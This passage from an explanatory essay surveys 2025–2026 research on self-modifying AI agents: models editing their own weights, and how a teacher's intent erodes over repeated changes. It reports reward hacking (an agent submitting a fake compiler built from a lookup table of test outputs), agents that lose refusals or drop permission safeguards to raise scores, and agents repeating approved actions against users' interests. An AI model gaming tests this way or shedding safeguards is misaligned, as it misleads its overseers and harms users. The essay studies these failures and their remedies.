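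They also forbade edits that multiply a whole matrix by one number and edits to the final steps that turn hidden states into words. Such edits can have the same effect as lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less likely word. Anyone running the model can change the temperature without changing its weights, so a gain from these edits would have shown nothing about self-modification.

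Their software enforced only some of these rules. It would not save a rescaled matrix or a change to the final steps, but the rule against stopping early appeared only in the written task. STOP's improvers had dropped written limits that nothing enforced. It is also unclear exactly what the rule forbids. An edit that makes 48 layers forget faster does not order the model to stop, but it does shorten some answers. With that edit, 182 right answers became wrong and 439 wrong answers became right.

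In the earlier sessions, nothing stopped the model's code from opening other files on the computer, which might have included the undamaged weights or the new problems. Fan and colleagues checked all 573 code runs and found none that had opened such files. They sealed the Python session for the eight later sessions.

### When the edited model makes the next edit

In all of Fan and colleagues' sessions, the original model made every edit. In *Self-WSP*, also from November 2026, an edited model can go on to edit itself. Qwen3.5-0.8B reads some of its weights and proposes an edit. If a fixed program adopts the edit, the changed model makes the next proposal. The prompt orders the model to improve its own numerical weights for mathematics and warns it, "Adopted weights generate your next decision."

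The program tries each edit on two batches of practice questions, with 128 in each batch in the main runs. It adopts the edit if neither batch gets worse and the two together gain at least three correct answers. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the best run raised accuracy from 11.8% to 61.0%, and one that continued longer reached 62.2%. On MATH-500, continued runs raised the best score from 7.0% to 32.2%. These were the best of many runs. The experimenters also picked six runs on each test by a fixed rule before the search began, and those gained an average of 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH-500.

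The model may have understood little about the edit that produced the 61.0%. It chose the first layer and the first two items on that layer's list. It multiplied part of the first item by −1.979, the average of the second item, and added the same number to the second. It explained that somebody had mistakenly multiplied these weights by about −1.979 and that it was removing the scaling. Undoing a multiplication requires division, so by its own account the model repeated the mistake. But the number of correct answers rose from 12 to 78 in one practice batch and from 20 to 87 in the other.

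Other explanations were worse. One was just a sentence about the price of a chair, which the model had copied from an answer to a practice question. The order of the list largely determined where the model edited. When the list ran in order of layers, 62% of the model's usable edits went to the first layer, compared with 2.9% when the experimenters shuffled the list.

They then replaced the model with a program that drew edits at random under the same rules as the shuffled runs. The model's proposals were no better than chance on GSM8K, the easier test, where the random program's best result was 32.8% and the model's was 31.9%. They were somewhat better than chance on MATH-500, where the model reached 17.3% and the random program found no improvement in the same number of tries.

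In a comparison that matters more for recursive self-improvement, the original model proposed every edit and only the copy that solved the problems changed. On average, this version did about as well as the one in which the model proposing the edits also changed. The edited model had become better at mathematics but no better at editing. The Darwin Gödel Machine had avoided this problem because its tasks and its edits were both programming. Here, an edit might multiply a row of weights by −2, which has little to do with solving a word problem.

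Most runs also stalled. The experimenters continued three MATH-500 runs, chosen in advance, for eight more rounds. One gained three points, one ended at its starting score, and one fell from 28.4% to 23.4%.

The original small model failed to finish about 90% of its answers, and nearly every answer that an edit turned from wrong to right was one the original had never finished. Astra repaired this weakness, and the 27B model found the same one in itself. All the large gains in language models here come from one family of models, whose failure to finish answers is unusually easy to repair. An agent that makes mistakes in algebra because it doesn't know enough algebra would probably gain much less, as Gemma did.

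### From an edited model to a successor

An edited model that makes the next edit is a successor, but the best models in *Self-WSP* each differed from their starting point in at most 0.2% of their weights. Good, by contrast, had in mind a machine that designs a new machine.

Astra has written the weights of neural networks directly, on a small scale. Starting from weights that were all zero, it wrote game-playing networks that played better than networks trained for 100 million steps with a standard method. It also wrote a Go-playing network with about 1.5 million weights, and repaired a failing controller for a simulated car in a single reply by changing 3.5% of its weights. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that models could write a strategy as ordinary code before they could write it as weights, so knowing how to play was apparently not the hardest part.

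These networks are tiny and don't take over Astra's work. Good's argument requires a machine to make another more capable than itself, and a leading model improving a very small one is no evidence of that. The experiments in which a model edited itself come closer, because the edited model outscored the original, though mainly by finishing its answers. The large models that companies sell still get their weights from long training runs.

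A model that makes its successor also needs a way to check it. Takehi and colleagues gave Astra two language models, one of which was sycophantic (it tended to tell users what they wanted to hear). Astra could not identify the sycophantic model from the weights alone, but it could when they let it inspect the models' attention patterns, which show what earlier text a model draws on as it reads and writes. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* describes a stricter test, in which a model could not run code or the network. The paper found that the model's reading of the weights amounted to local arithmetic combined with prior expectations.

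Astra's failure with the sycophantic model fits Salib's argument that a machine would struggle to find its own goal in its weights. Astra's success with the attention patterns suggests that observing a successor as it runs may reveal traits that inspecting its weights does not, at least if those traits show up in ordinary use.

### What people still decided

In none of these experiments did a model decide for itself that its weights, or another model's, should change. People also decided what counted as better, since they supplied the reference answers that scored each attempt. In *Self-WSP* a program that people had written chose which edits to keep, when to stop and which run to test at the end. Fan and colleagues left more to the model, which could refuse to submit an edit, and it used that freedom more often than not. Even there, the order stated how large a benefit would justify a change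 and which kinds of change did not count. (In its first session the 27B model's decision to withdraw did not take effect. The code that would have deleted the edit was in its last message, which the program never ran, so the edit stayed on the disk. Fan and colleagues went by what the model had said.)

Fan and colleagues recommend testing every new version a model makes of itself, for safety as well as task performance, and having a person approve it before use. Their own checks on the self-edited versions covered only mathematics. The edit from session 8 makes 48 layers forget earlier text faster. That helped with competition problems, but it might make the model worse in a long lesson, when it has to remember what a pupil said an hour ago.

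## How much of the original intent survives repeated changes, measured in 2025 and 2026

When the teacher tells the mathematics agent to become better at mathematics, she wants help explaining algebra to her class. After the agent has changed itself fifty times, her wish can influence it only through a series of substitutes, each of which may leave out part of what she wanted.

### From the wish to the next version

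The teacher first puts her intent into words, leaving out the explanations she takes for granted. An engineer then turns her words into a score that omits whatever a program can't easily grade.

Next, the agent proposes a change that it expects to raise the score. A new note or an edit to one layer of weights can also alter how the agent does other work. An acceptance test runs the changed agent on a limited sample of problems. If nothing in the sample calls for a certain behaviour, the agent can lose that behaviour and still pass. The version that passes goes into use and proposes the next change, so a lost behaviour stays lost unless somebody restores it or a later version happens to rediscover it.

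The teacher takes part only at the beginning. Later rounds consist of proposing, testing and replacing, and nobody goes back to ask what she meant. The engineer's specification can differ from her intent from the start, and repetition can widen the difference. The proofs about agents that keep their objective through a rewrite apply only to the score.

### Two calculations

Suppose that the agent has a habit of explaining its steps, and that each accepted change has a 0.99 chance of leaving the habit intact, independently of the other changes. The chance that the habit survives 50 changes is

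0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

The chance that a habit survives 69 changes is about one half. If the teacher cares about 20 such habits, she can expect about 12 to survive 50 changes. A check that caught nine out of ten losses would raise each habit's chance of surviving a single change to about 0.999, and its chance of surviving 50 changes to 0.95.

Acceptance tests don't pick changes at random, which makes independence a doubtful assumption. Suppose the agent has a safeguard that makes it ask the teacher before sending anything to parents. One proposed change adds 3 points to the score and keeps the safeguard. Another adds 5 points but drops the safeguard, perhaps because asking takes time. A test based only on the score would accept the second change, while a test that also required the safeguard to work would accept the first, which adds 2 fewer points.

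Trying more proposals before accepting one makes this worse. Suppose one proposal in ten drops the safeguard and gains 5 points, while the rest keep it and gain 3. A loop that accepts a single random proposal keeps the safeguard 90% of the time. A loop that tries ten and accepts the highest-scoring one keeps the safeguard only if all ten proposals do, which happens about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

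### Passing the tests without meeting the specification

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, each with a written specification and a set of visible tests. One task was to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. One agent wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of a hidden set. Later in the same search, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a fake compiler that looked up the answers there. The fake passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search ranked candidates only by visible tests, so it kept the fake compiler over the genuine one.

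The visible tests in SpecBench try one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combine features in ways the specification already requires. Zhao and colleagues measure the gap

Δ = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of hidden tests passed)

Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests grew with the size of the task. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points on tasks whose solution had more than 25,000. The gap that only one run in ten exceeded grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

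Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too strong. Deliberate tricks like the fake compiler were rare. More often, an agent wrote each feature separately and never made the features work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the part that grouped records could not find columns that another part had added. This looks at least partly like a lack of skill, and weaker models did have larger gaps. The user gets a faulty database either way, but the cause matters when choosing a remedy, because more tests help an agent that could do the job but didn't know it had to. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap on a database task fell from 35 points to 9, while the gap on the compiler task rose by 25 points.

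The agents in SpecBench wrote other software rather than changing themselves. But the Darwin Gödel Machine also ranks its agents by programming tests, and a self-editing loop that does so can misjudge its next version in the same way. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap either, and in some settings widened it.

### What agents lost, by the part they changed

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for harmful side effects in agents that change themselves. They examined weights, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which one or more agents carry out the steps of a job).

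| Part that changed | How it changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Models trained on tasks they had generated themselves | Every model tested became less safe; in two that the researchers tracked over 200 training steps, the decline was gradual |
| Weights | An agent that operates a computer trained on tasks built around its own failures | It carried out harmful orders it had previously refused, and stopped avoiding phishing sites |
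| Memory | A coding agent summarised strategies from three rounds of software repairs | It refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%; the share of such requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6% |
| Memory | Agents read records of past actions and the feedback on them | In more than 60% of cases, leading models repeated what had earned good feedback, against the interests of the user or the business |
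| Tools | Agents wrote tools and reused them | Over 76% of cases involved tools with possible security holes |
| Tools | Agents took tools from public sources | They failed to spot and reject malicious ones nearly 93% of the time |

Shao and colleagues also report that agents became less safe when a program optimised their workflow.

The coding agent is the most surprising case, because its weights stayed the same and the notes in its memory were about repairing ordinary software. Nobody had asked it to become more willing to write harmful code, but the repair tasks didn't reward refusing either. In the remaining quarter of cases, it apparently neither refused nor succeeded, so the share of successful requests understates how much more willing it became. Part of the drop in refusals may have come simply from placing a long text about getting code to work before each request, though a user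 would see the same behaviour whatever the cause.

The agents that learned from feedback failed in a different way. One was advising patients, and its records showed that reassurance had been well received. When a patient reported being shot, the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. The test shows that a record of past approval can outweigh an obvious need. But Shao and colleagues wrote its 40 cases themselves, with histories that pointed towards the wrong action, so the 60% figure doesn't measure how often this would happen in use.

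The figures for tools are weaker evidence of lost intent, because they include no baseline from before the agents changed. Language models often write insecure code without any self-modification, and an agent that accepts a malicious tool may have been just as likely to accept one from the start.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also acquire a trait from training data that never mentions that trait. Cloud and co-authors described this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a set-up in which researchers tell one model that it is obsessed with cats, have it continue sequences of numbers, and then train another model on the numbers alone. The second model sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal, and may start an answer with "Purrfect!"

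Researchers reliably produced the effect in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models when training them through OpenAI's service, and also found it in small Qwen and Gemma models. It does not always occur, and it may depend on the training method. LoRA, named as the cause in the 2026 paper's title, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that explanation is right, the effect may be less of a risk for a developer who trains all of a successor's weights. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its training service, so outsiders can't easily check whether the explanation applies to the GPT models.

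If the mathematics agent writes 10,000 solutions and a successor trains on them, a person could read every solution, find nothing wrong, and still miss a trait that the successor picks up from them. Testing the successor's behaviour would be a better check, but only if somebody thought to test for that trait. Few people would test a mathematics program for traits unrelated to mathematics, such as its opinion of cats.

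### Why known failures stayed in use

The main finding of *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* is that detecting a failure doesn't remove it. Zhang and colleagues, who are not the group that built the Darwin Gödel Machine, studied small programs that need permission for actions such as reading a session's data, writing a file or using a tool. A language model that never changed, which they called the editor, repeatedly rewrote each program to lower its running cost. They told the editor to preserve all the permission rules. But in the tool tasks, for example, getting approval cost 12 units and using the tool cost 1, so the most obvious way to lower the cost was to ask for approval less often.

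A separate record listed what each program did. A program counted as unsafe if it took any action without permission. To count as fully correct, it also had to complete all the work it was allowed to do, so a program could not pass by refusing everything.

The clearest losses came in tasks where a program needed a user's consent. For the first three rounds, the acceptance test covered only half the kinds of situation in the full set. By the third round, the programs cost 70.6% less to run, but only 15.3% were still safe. If each change had carried a 1% risk of loss, 97% would still have been safe. As with the change worth 5 points, the difference is much easier to explain by selection than by accidental damage.

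The full set of tests came into use in the fourth round, but by the twelfth only 33.3% of these programs were safe. This was because each round compared the current program with two proposed replacements and kept the current one if all three failed, so a faulty program stayed in use even after the tests had found the fault.

Repairs also worked better when the editor revised the original, correct program instead of the failed version. After six rounds of revision, 14 of the 42 failed programs were still unsafe when the editor worked from the failed version, compared with one when it worked from the original. When the original was put back into use during the repair, none were unsafe at any point. Stronger editors had less need of the original. GPT-5.6 Sol repaired all 42 by the end even when it started from the failed versions, though some unsafe programs ran in the meantime.

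Outdated scores caused the other kind of persistence, in which 22 archives kept selecting unsafe programs. A typical unsafe program stored the result of a permission check and repeated the check only if a version number changed. This was safe until the researchers introduced delegated permission, which someone further up the chain could withdraw without changing that number. The program then kept acting after its permission was withdrawn, but it was still selected because its high score predated the new rule. All 22 archives also held a correct program with a lower old score.

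Recomputing the scores under the new rules fixed most of this. On fresh tests that combined events in new ways, unsafe programs fell from 25 of 48 to 3. In a related experiment with 72 runs, rechecking only the programs that the editor would revise left 22 unsafe programs in use, but rechecking programs before putting them into use removed all 22, as measured by the main tests.

Keeping the programs correct moderately reduced the savings. In the largest comparison, which had 288 runs of each loop, the loop that always revised its latest version cut running costs by 60.9%, but only 193 of its final programs were fully correct. When the loop could restore an earlier version that still passed, all 288 were correct and the saving was 43.5%. Some of the first loop's extra 17 percentage points came from skipping work that the programs were supposed to do. Testing cost more than the revisions saved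 when each version handled only one batch of work. At 100 batches per version, total costs including testing were about 65% of the original program's.

These results come from tasks with exact rules and a correct program to fall back on. The teacher has no list of everything she means by a good explanation, and the agent she started with may already have been poor at explaining. The editor that proposed repairs also stayed the same throughout, so the experiments don't show what happens when it changes too.

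### Measuring drift

One possible remedy is to measure how far a system has moved from where it started. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, did this for a model that repeatedly revised its answers. Their drift index compares the model's latest answer with its first one:

drift = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

Each term runs from 0, meaning no change, to 1. "Distribution" refers to the overall spread of recent answers, and "structure" to features such as length and lists. The researchers fitted the weights and a threshold of 0.44 to a small set of examples that people had labelled. The process stops if drift passes the threshold, if an answer breaks all of its constraints, or if quality seems likely to fall back.

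Comparing with the first answer is sensible, because a long series of small steps would look harmless if each were compared only with the one before. But the index measures any difference, whether or not something has been lost. Suppose the mathematics agent stops explaining its answers. The structure term might be 0.9 and vocabulary 0.5, while meaning and distribution might each be 0.2, because the topic and results are much the same. The index would be about 0.38, and the process would continue. Replacing a muddled wrong answer with a clear right one could easily score higher.

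Across 189 tasks, quality rose by 18.3% on programming, 16.8% on mathematics and 3.8% on truthfulness. Average drift stayed between 0.32 and 0.36. The model broke none of its constraints on the programming and mathematics tasks, but it broke them 170 times on the truthfulness tasks, and 91 of those violations were fabrications.

Sahoo and colleagues did not run the same process without the safeguards, so it is unclear how much of this was due to them. They say an unmonitored process would probably have drifted more. Their paper also gives conflicting figures for how many tasks settled on a stable answer, 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another. The model's weights never changed. A program gave the model feedback on what was wrong with its answer and prompted it for a better one, so the results are weak evidence about a model that edits itself. The process required up to 20 rounds of revision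 per task, as well as human labelling, which would have to be repeated for new kinds of task.

### Adding the missing part to the test

People want secure code, but tests often leave security out because code with a security hole can still work. In *PRECEPT*, Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026) showed three coding agents the security tests that their code had failed, and the agents fixed the code 85.7% of the time. Almost none of the improvement carried over to a new session, where they made the same type of mistake in 26.7% of later attempts, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never seen the earlier failure. No agent saved the lesson unless asked to.

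PRECEPT gives an agent a library of written security principles and revises the library after the agent's failures. The library starts as published advice, which tends to be too general. Revisions to a principle about redirecting users to other web pages, for instance, gradually add when it applies, what the code must check and what it must still allow. Copies of the same model propose the revisions. The agent then does the tasks again with and without each revision, which is kept only if the results give evidence that it helps and the agent still writes enough working code.

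The limit on lost function addresses the problem in the 0.99 calculation. PRECEPT allows the rate of working code to fall by no more than 3 percentage points, and it measures the fall from the original agent, not from the previous version. Suppose that an agent starts with a rate of 100% and each revision costs it 1% of what it has left. Compared only with the version before, all 50 revisions would pass, and the rate would fall to about 61%. Measured from the original, the fourth revision would bring the total loss to 3.9 points and fail. (In practice the measurements are noisy, so PRECEPT rejects a revision only when it is clearly below the limit.)

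On unfamiliar types of task, the share of working code that was also secure rose from 80–82% to 97–98%, and the agents wrote at least as much working code as before. Repeated mistakes fell to 11.5%, compared with 15.0% when agents relied on notes they had written on request. In a shorter run that accepted every revision it could apply, 90.0% of working code was secure, compared with 96.4% for the full method at the same stage. An acceptance test can therefore preserve more of what people want, if someone has written a test for it.

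Each round of testing ran an agent on 507 training tasks with the current library and again with the revised one. The three main runs lasted 56 to 71 steps, and each produced 14 to 17 accepted new versions of the library. Some of the lessons caused harm. One was to fill in templates with a particular Python function, which misread the double braces in some web pages. The code stayed secure, but attempts that used this lesson failed their ordinary tests 72% of the time, compared with 33% for the others.

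The library records where each principle came from and which step last changed it, so people can tell which principles they wrote and which the system added, and can remove a bad one. Ordinary notes have no such record. If the teacher opened the mathematics agent's notes after 50 changes, both she and the agent might be unable to tell her instructions from the agent's summaries of them.

PRECEPT did not help with larger projects. When Guo and colleagues had one of the agents add features to real software, 13.5% of its working code was secure without any guidance, and 13.0% was secure with a library that had evolved on such projects. The agent typically used its tools 108 times on each job, compared with 9 on the small tasks. The researchers examined 30 jobs in which the code worked but was insecure. In 10 of them the agent never opened the library, and in another 16 it never went back to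 the library after its first edit.
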